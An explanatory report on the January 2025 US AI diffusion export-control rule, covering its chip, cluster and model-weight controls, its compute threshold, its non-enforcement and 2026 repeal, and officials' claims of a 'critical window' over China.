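# The "critical window" case for the January 2025 AI diffusion rule

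## What was the AI diffusion rule, and what became of it?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule, was a United States export-control regulation that the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. It put worldwide controls on advanced AI chips and, for the first time, on the weights (learned parameters) of the most powerful AI models, and it sorted countries into three groups with different access to both. Officials defended it partly by arguing that the United States held a short lead over China in a period that would largely settle who leads in AI. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

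### The agency and the form of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that sets and enforces export controls, wrote the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traced the bureau's authority in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports and requires him to do so mainly through Commerce. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them, to send them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to someone else within the same foreign country. A chip that left the United States lawfully can therefore remain under American rules long after the sale. BIS also grants "licence exceptions", which allow whole classes of transactions without individual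 licences.

BIS has used these powers to limit China's access to AI chips since October 2022, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the diffusion rule, sellers already needed a licence to ship such chips to China, to most of the Middle East, and to any company in the world with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Those older controls stayed in force throughout the events below. In January 2025, the diffusion rule extended the licence requirement to the rest of the world.

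BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A US agency normally publishes a proposal, collects public comments and only then issues a final rule with legal force. An interim final rule has legal force before the agency takes comments, and the agency may revise it in response to them. BIS invited comments until 15 May 2025, the day most of the obligations were due to begin, and the docket held 67 comments when the period closed.

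Like other US regulations, this one has a preamble, which gives the agency's reasons, and a binding part, which amends the Code of Federal Regulations, the standing collection of federal rules. A preamble creates no obligations, but the agency has to justify the rule there, so it contains most of the official reasoning about AI and its timing. BIS opened the preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) with the 2018 Act, which ties national security to American leadership in science and technology, and then discussed what hostile actors might do with advanced AI. It also cited the Act's requirement that rules be predictable and adaptable as its reason for giving companies four months to prepare.

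### Why chips, clusters and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers make one by training it. For a language model, chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, calculate how to change each adjustable number in the model to reduce the error, and make those changes. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. Developers have found that, with methods held equal, more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so regulators use it as a stand-in for capability. It is only a rough measure, since better methods can get the same result with fewer operations.

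The diffusion rule's threshold was 10^26 operations. One Nvidia H100, the chip that most Western AI companies were buying in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so it would need a little over 3,000 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about four months at that peak speed. Training runs never hold the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At a third of peak speed, ten thousand chips would need nearly a year, and a hundred thousand would need about five weeks.

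Because the chips must pool their results at each turn of the loop before any can go on, owners pack thousands into one data centre and join them with very fast links. A few hundred chips in a university basement can run a finished model or adapt a small one, but they cannot train a frontier model in any useful time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a trade-law firm's summary, describes large clusters as "necessary to train" the most advanced models. A government worried about frontier training will therefore care less about any single chip than about how much computing power one buyer or country can assemble. BIS measured that power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.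 Adding up TPP lets a regulator compare a shipment of old chips with a smaller one of new chips.

The adjusted numbers that remain after training are called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware to run them can use the model without the cluster or the months of training that produced it, and a file is far easier to smuggle than a warehouse of servers. Controls on chips alone would therefore leave a gap, since a rival who could not train a frontier model might still steal one. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the running model (closed-weight models). Export controls can protect only closed weights, because open weights are already public.

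Another gap, which matters for what happened in 2026, is that a company can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre without ever possessing them. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### What the rule did

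The rule aimed to keep adversaries from the inputs to advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to pursue this aim. First, BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It waived the requirement almost entirely for the United States' closest partners, kept the existing restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and limited total computing power for everyone in between, with an exemption for small orders. Second, it put model weights on the control list for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.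 BIS would presume against granting licences for these, though users in the partner countries could receive the weights without one. The control excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered less as open models improved. Third, BIS offered data-centre operators a trusted status that would free them from applying for a licence for each shipment if they met security requirements. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists among these the vetting of owners, staff and suppliers, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest standard that the US government applies to ordinary commercial cloud services.

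### From draft to repeal

A draft of the rule dated 10 December 2024 leaked before publication. Chip and AI executives objected that the controls would hold back development, and European Union officials worried about the EU's supply of chips. US officials presented the rule to reporters on a press call on 12 January 2025. BIS issued it the next day, with immediate effect, and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published it on 15 January.

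The rule took effect at once, but its licence requirements would bind exporters only from 15 May 2025. Shipments already on their way that day could be completed under the old terms until 16 June. Companies could use the new exceptions and apply for trusted status immediately, and BIS meant to count chips against the national limits retroactively from 1 January 2025. BIS gave data-centre operators a year, until 15 January 2026, to comply with three paragraphs of their conditions.

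Neither date ended up mattering, because on 13 May 2025 Commerce said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and that it would rescind and replace it. GAO noticed that Commerce had "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF, dated a day earlier. "Initiated" was accurate, as Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

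That took eighteen months. The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda scheduled a proposed replacement for August, but the month passed without one, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. In January 2026 BIS changed how it would review licences for certain chip sales to China, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), but this was a separate measure. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office for review, and by 13 March it had withdrawn the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to its agenda entry, that rule would have rescinded only "portions" of the diffusion framework.

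*US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026), a Bloomberg report on what was evidently the same document, described a draft that would have required US approval to send any AI chip anywhere in the world. The draft clearly resembled the Biden rule. Commerce had already responded to earlier coverage of it by saying "we will not" go back to the diffusion framework. The department has not brought back the framework's full structure of country groups and limits, but its statement did not rule out worldwide licensing, which it was considering that same month.

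In a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the order to stop enforcing the diffusion rule was. That order was itself legally a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The diffusion rule was still legally in effect. Exporters who had shipped chips relying on a press release therefore faced some legal risk, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. The risk was perhaps remote, since the government itself had told exporters the rule would not apply.

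BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule on the renting of chips by Chinese companies. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal ("super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI). The page reference, 91 FR 74970, comes from an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), but several law firms confirm the substance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists among the removed parts the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for partner countries and small orders, and the trusted status for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survive: an exception for companies that manufacture or develop chips, and the worldwide reach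 of the provision that brings certain foreign-made chips under US control. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could in principle amend the text, but the repeal is already in force.

BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones. Exporters now need a licence for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates, and for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil unless the recipient is an American company. Exporters also need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if they know a data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 750 H100s. WilmerHale calls that threshold notably low, less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a buyer import as a small order. The two figures measure different things, since the old one covered purchases by buyers outside the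 embargoed countries and the new one covers use by companies from inside them. Still, the administration that repealed the diffusion rule has written a stricter control on Chinese firms' remote access than the one it inherited. BIS states in the new rule that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA quotes in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). No company had to obtain a licence under the diffusion rule, and its limits never constrained any country.

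## What does the rule's preamble say about advanced AI, and does it say when?

After citing the 2018 Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) devoted a part of the preamble to the "Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI Models". It did not argue there, as the critical-window case does, that a particular period was decisive. From the opening of the preamble to the end of its account of the risks, BIS gave no date by which a model would become dangerous, and the only period it described was "the past decade", during which models had improved. In the same text, it did not use the words "window", "frontier" or "transformative", and it did not mention China, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) or superintelligence (AI that far outdoes them).

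### What BIS claimed, and how firmly

BIS wrote that models had become much better at reasoning, coding, and recognising and producing images and speech. People could use them to write text and code, and the models could increasingly support AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers or physical equipment. Laypeople could therefore do work that used to take special training, such as writing software or using scientific tools. BIS thought performance might keep improving as developers made models larger and more efficient. It reported that experts across the US government had concluded that better models would let malicious actors do things that "pose profound risks" to American security and foreign policy.

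In this argument, models are dangerous because they supply skill that the user lacks, which is also what makes them useful. BIS's main example was a dual-use model (one with both civilian and military uses) trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice to design and make a weapon cheaply. The troubleshooting advice probably matters more, because a beginner with a written protocol still fails at steps it doesn't explain, and until now he has needed an expert to tell him why.

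BIS stated some of these claims much more firmly than others, as its verbs show.

| Claim | BIS's verb | When | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models have improved in many fields | "have shown" | Past decade | BIS, citing no one |
| Models help laypeople do skilled work | "can increasingly" | Present | BIS, citing no one |
| Performance keeps improving | "may continue" | No date | BIS, citing no one |
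| Better models let malicious actors endanger US security | "will enable" | As capabilities improve | Unnamed government experts |
| Models help with military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and human rights abuses | "have the potential to" | No date | Intelligence community, February 2024 |
| A chemical or biological model helps non-experts make weapons | "could lower" | No date | BIS's own example |
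| Advances in AI make it easier for states and others to develop weapons of mass destruction | "may lower" | No date | Homeland Security, April 2024 |
| Models bring economic and social benefits | "have the potential to" | When trusted users hold them securely | Unnamed government experts |

Only one of the claims about danger uses "will", and it is conditional. BIS wrote that models will enable malicious actors "as the capabilities of these models continue to improve", but the preceding sentence says that improvement "may" continue. BIS therefore predicted only that this danger may arise. Someone who doubted that larger models would keep improving could accept every sentence in the passage and still expect no new danger.

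### The authorities behind the claims

BIS named two reports. It took its list of dangers from the first, the annual threat assessment of 5 February 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The list covered military and intelligence applications, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, offensive cyber operations, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. BIS cited the second, a Department of Homeland Security report of 26 April 2024 on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for the claim that AI may make such weapons easier for governments and others to develop.

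BIS took no date from either report. Both were at least eight months old when BIS cited them, so neither could account for models released later in 2024. As BIS paraphrased them, both agencies were also more cautious than BIS, describing what AI had the potential to do or might do. BIS attributed the stronger "will" to unnamed "experts from across the U.S. government." It cited the intelligence assessment in the next sentence, perhaps as support, but a statement about potential cannot support a statement about what will happen. The experts may have had better evidence, such as classified assessments or tests of unreleased models, but BIS cited none in that passage.

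The weapons claim has the most support in the passage, since both agencies made it and BIS gave an example. It is also the least relevant to a contest with China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and does not need AI to help non-experts build weapons. The worry about non-experts applies to terrorists and small groups. A rival state would gain most from military and intelligence uses, cyber operations and surveillance, and BIS gave each of these no more than a phrase.

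The weapons claim also fits awkwardly with a control on model weights. A novice who asks a chatbot for help never receives the weights, which stay on the developer's servers, so the new control would not have affected him. However, someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals of dangerous requests, and pass the altered model to people with no skill. This is a plausible route to the harm that BIS described, but it requires a capable thief as well as a novice.

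### Reasons to act early that need no date

BIS gave one reason for haste that does not depend on when dangerous models will arrive. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the bureau noted that Chinese companies had evaded earlier chip controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. It considered the risk greater for model weights, because anyone who has copied them can instantly send them anywhere in the world. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so a control on them is useful only if it is in force before they are stolen.

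This is a good argument for acting early, but it would apply equally well in 2022 or 2028, provided the dangerous model did not yet exist. A critical-window argument also has to show that the same measures would achieve much less if the government took them a few years later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came a little closer to a timetable in its guidance for companies, which called the rule a "three-year roadmap" meant to give industry predictability while reducing the risks from the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". BIS declined to set chip allocations for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. The guidance does not present the three years as the period in which AI leadership would be settled. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), published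 the day BIS issued the rule, described it as setting terms for the market that would produce the world's most powerful technological systems "in the coming years".

The phrase "at any given time" commits BIS to the view that the risk lies in whichever models are the most advanced at the moment. On that view, a model that was too dangerous to export in 2025 may be unremarkable by 2027. That makes sense for military competition, where being ahead of the other side matters most. It makes much less sense for weapons of mass destruction, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer once a better model exists.

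### What the December draft said

BIS had been more definite in its draft of the rule a month earlier, in December. The trade publication Inside AI Policy leaked that draft, and *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes it at some length. BIS wrote that technical experts across the government "agree" that "the next generation of models", which it defined as models trained on 10^26 operations, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten US security.

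The draft gave no calendar date, but a reader could estimate one. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, put 10^26 operations at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models then in existence. Transformer reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, the first model trained with 10^26 operations would arrive around the middle of 2025. BIS also suggested a short timeline when it set the limits for trusted data centres, because it treated "12 months" and "one generation" as the same length of time. BIS was therefore in effect predicting that models would become markedly more dangerous within about a year.

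In the published account of risks, the closest sentence is the one about what models will enable "as the capabilities of these models continue to improve". It differs from the draft in several ways:

- The draft tied the danger to a generation of models and a number of operations, while the published sentence ties it to improvement in general.
- The published sentence describes a larger effect. Models that would have reduced barriers now "enable" malicious actors, and activities that would have threatened security now pose "profound risks" to it.
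- Both versions rely on experts across the government, but those experts "agree" in the draft and "have determined" in the final text, which sounds more like an official finding.

So BIS made the prediction stronger and its timing vaguer. The draft's version could be tested once a developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations. If that model had clearly not made weapons or cyberattacks easier, the result would have counted against the experts. No single event could refute the published sentence, because BIS could always answer that capabilities had not yet improved enough. The final rule still uses 10^26 operations as the threshold at which the control on weights begins.

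It is unclear why the wording changed. Other agencies may have objected to such a specific forecast, or the drafters may have decided they could not defend a definite claim about untested systems. That concern would have had some basis, since BIS noted in the draft that no model above the threshold was thought to exist. The experts were therefore agreeing about systems nobody had been able to examine. Regulators often have to act on forecasts, so that does not make this one unreasonable, but "agree" makes it sound like an observation.

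### What the compute threshold assumes

BIS needed a way to tell which models were dangerous, and it chose training compute. Gibson Dunn quotes the bureau's finding that the number of operations used in training is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The bureau needed this finding for the control on weights. The chip limits rest on the same idea, because limiting large clusters restricts capable models only if those models require large clusters.

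A major advantage of compute is that people other than the developer can measure it. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer is using and for how long, even if it doesn't know what the resulting model can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive's copy of the binding text, includes a new warning sign for cloud companies that relies on this. A company that helps a customer from outside the partner countries train a model above the threshold should ask whether the customer means to export the weights, and should apply for a licence if so. Buyers of chips in partner countries had to certify that they would not rent them to such customers for such training without BIS's permission. The exporter collected the certificate, and had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.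 At a third of their peak speed, that many chips would take about seven months to reach 10^26 operations, so exporters had to tell BIS about the buyers who could plausibly train such a model.

Before training starts, developers also plan how much compute they will use, but they can't test what a model can do until it exists. This is a strong point in favour of using compute in a rule meant to be in force before a dangerous model exists.

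Training operations are harder to count abroad. BIS claimed authority over closed models that foreign developers train on controlled chips anywhere in the world, but Gibson Dunn doubted that developers outside the United States would learn of the claim, let alone submit to it. A model's weights do not include a reliable record of how many operations produced them, so without cooperation from the developer or whoever supplied the chips, BIS would have had to estimate the number.

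Three assumptions come with the proxy, and each is open to challenge.

One assumption is that a given amount of compute will keep producing roughly the same performance. BIS wrote that models improve through both "scale and efficiency", but a count of operations captures only scale. Suppose that better methods halve the operations needed for a given performance each year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would then take half as many in January 2026 and a quarter as many in January 2027, so by the last year of the three-year roadmap a developer could match it while staying far below the threshold. The true rate is uncertain, but there is little doubt that methods are becoming more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models from different years on a single scale of ability and estimated how fast training methods were becoming more efficient.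 Its estimates were higher than those of earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. BIS could have lowered the threshold to keep up, but Gibson Dunn expected the agency to raise it.

Another assumption is that a model's danger rises with its performance. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had disputed this before the diffusion rule existed. In October 2024, BIS was proposing to make developers report to the government on models above a compute threshold. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), ITIF called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". It argued that some models that took a great deal of compute might pose little threat, while better-performing models that took less might pose much more. It wanted thresholds based on tested performance, which BIS would adjust as capabilities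 changed.

The diffusion rule's control could have missed the kind of model that BIS used to illustrate the danger, a specialised one trained on biological sequences. Such models can be far smaller than general-purpose ones, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had recognised this by setting a separate reporting threshold for them at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The diffusion rule had a single threshold of 10^26, and a biological model could have fallen well below it unless someone had built it on an enormous scale.

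A model's danger may also rise unevenly with its performance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the gains from ever-larger training runs were shrinking, but that a fairly small gain might be enough to "unlock" a risky capability. If so, a model just above the threshold could be much more dangerous than one just below it, or no more dangerous at all, and one could not tell which from the number of training operations. CSET also observed that users were getting record results from existing models by using them more inventively. Such gains do not add to the count of training operations.

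The third assumption is that compute can also measure what happens to a model after its first training. Developers often take an open-weight model and train it further. Perkins Coie explains that BIS would have controlled the resulting closed model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A developer who started from an open model of 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore have added up to another 10^26 before the result needed a licence. This was a sensible way to protect ordinary commercial adaptation, but the weapons risk depends on what the extra training teaches. A small amount of training on well-chosen laboratory data could do more harm than a large amount on company emails.

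### The exemption for open-weight models

BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one because withholding them accomplishes nothing when anyone can download a model at least as powerful. The control could therefore have kept a dangerous capability from an adversary only while closed models stayed ahead of open ones. That is a window of a kind, but when it closed would have depended on the progress of open-weight developers, including any in China.

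BIS's judgement of open-weight models was explicitly about the present. Gibson Dunn quotes BIS's assessment that they were "currently less powerful" than closed models, and in the December draft BIS wrote that the benefits of letting developers publish weights "currently outweigh" the risks. BIS did not estimate in either statement how long this would remain true.

Perkins Coie summarised the exemption as covering closed models trained on fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. That minimum depends on the training methods assumed. Suppose the best open model performed as well as closed models trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, but its developer had needed only 5 × 10^25. Assuming the closed developers' methods, the exemption would reach up to 3 × 10^26 operations, but assuming the open developer's methods, it would stop at 5 × 10^25. That is below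 the general threshold, so the exemption would cover only models that were already uncontrolled.

An open model that did more with less compute would therefore weaken both the proxy and the assessment that open models were behind. On 30 January 2025, seventeen days after BIS issued the rule, Gibson Dunn warned its clients that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since released R1, an open-weight model that approached the best closed ones. The firm thought that R1, and the prospect of training powerful models with less compute, called "key assumptions" of the rule into question.

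## What did officials say about a critical window?

On Sunday 12 January 2025, a day before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, senior officials explained it on a press call. They gave a rough time for the arrival of very capable AI and an estimate of how far the United States was ahead of China, both of which BIS had left out of the preamble's account of the risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan spoke under their own names, and reporters left several other officials unnamed. The fullest account, Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*, dates the call 13 January, but the other outlets that give a day say it was Sunday.

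### The lead and the window

The administration had eight days left in office, and much of the criticism concerned the timing. John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, was disappointed to see "a policy shift of this magnitude" days before a new president took over. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the rules an attempt to "jam President Trump", according to Axios' *AI+* (2025).

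Explaining why the administration would not wait, one of the unnamed officials told reporters that "time is really of the essence" because "we believe we're in a critical window right now, particularly vis-a-vis China". The official said estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts". Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* includes the same quotes, and its reporter took the official to mean that American leadership in AI, especially in models, was fragile.

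A lead in months compares one country's present with the other's past. If Chinese developers were six months behind in January 2025, their best models were about as good as the best American models of July 2024. If they were 18 months behind, the match was with July 2023. Those are very different situations. At the 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI had estimated, a developer six months behind would be using about half as much compute as the leaders, and one 18 months behind about a tenth. (This holds only if compute accounts for the whole gap. Better methods could narrow it.)

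In the reported remarks, the official did not say whose estimates these were, how anyone had compared the models, or when the window would close. The official may have meant that the lead is short and the United States could soon lose it, or that something decisive will happen soon and whichever country is ahead then will stay ahead. Only the second argument makes this period more important than any other with a short lead. The official went from the size of the lead to the urgency without naming a decisive event, so a listener would have had to find one in what Sullivan said on the same call.

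The official also cited the risk of stockpiling, which does not depend on the lead. Buyers who see a control coming have a motive to buy early. The official pointed to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, which bought enough chips to supply its base stations "for years" before strict American controls reached it. Outlets differ on what would have set off the rush, with Export Compliance Daily citing a delay in issuing the rule, and Axios and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily citing a freeze by the incoming administration. Axios adds that China would have tried to set up remote computing facilities in third countries.

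The Huawei comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies already needed a licence for advanced AI chips in January 2025, wherever in the world they were buying. Any stockpiling would have had to go through smugglers, front companies or rented data centres. BIS guarded against part of the problem by counting shipments towards the country limits from 1 January, but it gave exporters 120 days before the licence requirements applied. That is two thirds of a six-month lead, or a little under a quarter of an 18-month one. Other officials on the call presented the delay as an advantage because it left time for comments and changes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every minute counts.

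### Who said it

Most outlets attribute the window claim to an unnamed official. Defense One cites a "senior White House official", and Axios cites a senior administration official. One outlet, Fox Business, names Sullivan. Its *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* reports that he spoke of a "critical time window" when a reporter asked whether the administration had consulted Donald Trump's team, and that he put the American lead at six to 18 months.

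A transcript would settle the matter, but the White House does not seem to have published one. Its *Press Briefings* archive lists press calls from 14 and 19 December 2024 and nothing for 12 January 2025.

Fox Business may have named the person whom the other outlets agreed not to name. Officials often make opening remarks on the record and then take questions on condition of anonymity, and this was an answer to a question. Sullivan's attributed remarks and the unnamed official's both include the phrase "from our perspective", though colleagues who have prepared together tend to talk alike. But Defense One quotes Sullivan by name elsewhere in the same article, so its reporter may have heard two different people. Fox Business also words the remark slightly differently and puts only three words in quotation marks.

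The safest attribution is therefore to a senior administration official, possibly Sullivan. The speaker's identity matters a little for the weight of the estimate, because a national security adviser sees intelligence about Chinese models that a junior colleague might not. But nobody on the call cited any, and an estimate with no named author or method is difficult to check, whoever repeated it.

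### Sullivan on superhuman AI

Sullivan told reporters on the call that many leading AI developers were projecting that AI would outdo people in subjects as different as physics, biology and electrical engineering "in the very near future". This remark is not in dispute, and *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025) has the longest version of it. He thought the projection had economic and technological implications, and "fairly profound" ones for national security.

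He was reporting a forecast by companies and gave no government estimate of whether it was right. He did not name the developers, define "very near", or say whose capabilities AI would exceed. His choice of fields suggests he meant specialists, since most people have no skill in electrical engineering.

Developers who make such forecasts know their unreleased systems better than anyone else does, but they also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, which gives them a reason to be optimistic in public. An official can sensibly prepare for a merely possible outcome if the stakes are high enough, and Sullivan may have been doing that.

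In the preamble, government experts expected improving models to help malicious actors, which is mainly a reason to keep models away from terrorists and hostile states. Sullivan relied instead on private developers, who expected AI to surpass people in science and engineering. Their forecast is a reason to worry about which country has the best models, because a country with superhuman engineering might gain an advantage in almost everything, including the design of the next models. The critical-window argument depends on the developers' forecast, for which officials claimed no expertise of their own.

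Sullivan concluded from the forecast that the United States had to "preserve, protect and extend" its leadership in AI and spread the benefits of American AI abroad, including by helping to build data centres that run AI applications, Fox Business reported. The second duty explains why the administration did not simply stop exporting chips. It wanted other countries to run American models but did not want the most advanced training to move there.

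### Keeping training at home

Sullivan defended that division by telling reporters that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in America or in its closest allies. Export Compliance Daily quotes him as saying it would not go offshore "like chips and batteries", which the country had needed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back.

The reasoning seems to be that factories and data centres attract suppliers, skilled workers and further investment, so preventing a move is much easier than reversing it. If so, the time to act is when companies are choosing their sites, and in early 2025 they were choosing sites for very large clusters. This is also a kind of window, but it doesn't depend on a forecast of superhuman AI or on how far China lags behind.

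The comparison with chips fits the rule imperfectly. Much of the chipmaking that left the United States went to Taiwan and South Korea, and both were among the 18 partners that could buy AI chips without limit, so a company could have moved a lot of training there too. The main restraint was on American companies with universal trusted status, which had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. Batteries are a closer match for the security worry because China dominates that industry, but older controls already kept the best chips out of China. The rule added a barrier to large training clusters in countries treated less favorably than the 18 partners but less strictly than China.

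The administration's other statements that week had the same theme. The White House wrote in its fact sheet on the rule that it was essential to keep "this critical technology" from moving offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". In his foreign policy speech on 13 January, President Biden also argued that the country "must not offshore artificial intelligence as we once did with computer chips", as quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Biden's Parting Shot on AI*.

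The fact sheet's two goals conflict, because American companies have to export many chips for the world's AI to run on American rails but hold many back to avoid offshoring the technology. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Sullivan credited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with pressing him on the case for exports. Andreessen had argued that a national security adviser should care whether the world's AI applications run on American systems or another country's, which Sullivan called "a very fair point".

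### Raimondo, Estevez and the written statements

On the call, Raimondo said that the United States led in AI development and chip design and that it was "critical that we keep it that way" (Fortune, 2025). She used "critical" to describe the lead, and did not claim that the period was special or forecast when AI would reach any particular level. She also warned that adversaries could use AI to "run nuclear simulations, develop bio weapons and advance their military", according to Defense One.

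She also presented the rule as one that would change with the technology. She told reporters that the threshold for controlling closed models would "move up automatically as the frontier moves", according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products*. She was apparently referring to the exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, although that level rises only when open models improve. She wanted "ordinary commercial business in AI to continue uninterrupted", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and expected the next administration to amend the rule after reading the comments.

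In BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, wrote that AI had progressed rapidly for a decade and "will only grow more powerful". He was more confident than the rule's preamble, where BIS wrote only that performance "may continue" to improve. Matthew Borman, his acting assistant secretary for export administration, was more guarded, describing the controls as countering the "potential" use of AI in weapons systems and other military activities.

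BIS was also firmer in the body of the release than in the preamble. In the preamble, it cited government experts for the claim that models "will enable" malicious actors, and it listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations and surveillance as potential uses. In the release, it dropped the attribution and said models "will" enable those uses, so a reader would think BIS had predicted these harms outright.

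In its fact sheet, the White House said that powerful AI in the wrong hands had "the potential to exacerbate" risks such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and mass surveillance. It also made the stronger claim that "countries of concern actively employ AI", including American-made AI, "in this way". That is easy to believe of surveillance and cyber operations, but much harder to accept for weapons of mass destruction, for which the fact sheet gives no evidence. On timing, the White House wrote only that AI was "quickly becoming central" to security and economic strength.

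The press release and the fact sheet refer to "countries of concern" without naming China, and neither gives the size of the American lead. This may be ordinary diplomatic caution, since the administration was trying to keep relations with Beijing stable. Officials seem to have been less reserved in private. Axios reported that every background conversation its columnists had held with Biden's senior aides "came back to China", and that the aides were unusually blunt about it.

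### Sullivan's last week in office

Sullivan was making the security case for AI policy before the rule. In October 2024, he launched a presidential memorandum on AI and national security at the National Defense University (Sullivan, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The day before, an official told reporters that the administration had spent "the last year or so" on it (White House, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach*, 2024).

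On 13 January 2025, the day after the press call on the diffusion rule, he took questions in the White House briefing room. A reporter asked directly why the administration was announcing chip restrictions in its final days. In the official transcript, White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2025), he does not mention a window or a lead of six to 18 months. He replied that officials had been working on the rule for "going on a year", that balancing protection against access had taken many meetings, and that it "ultimately came together towards the end". This makes the January date look like the result of a slow process. (On the call he had put the work at eight months, and in the fact sheet the White House wrote of ten months of consultation.)

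Both explanations may be true, since officials may have finished late and then believed that their successors would not have time to start again. But the on-the-record answer about timing concerned when the work was finished, so the window may not fully explain the date. Sullivan used the phrase "this critical period" at the briefing, but he was talking about the handover between presidents.

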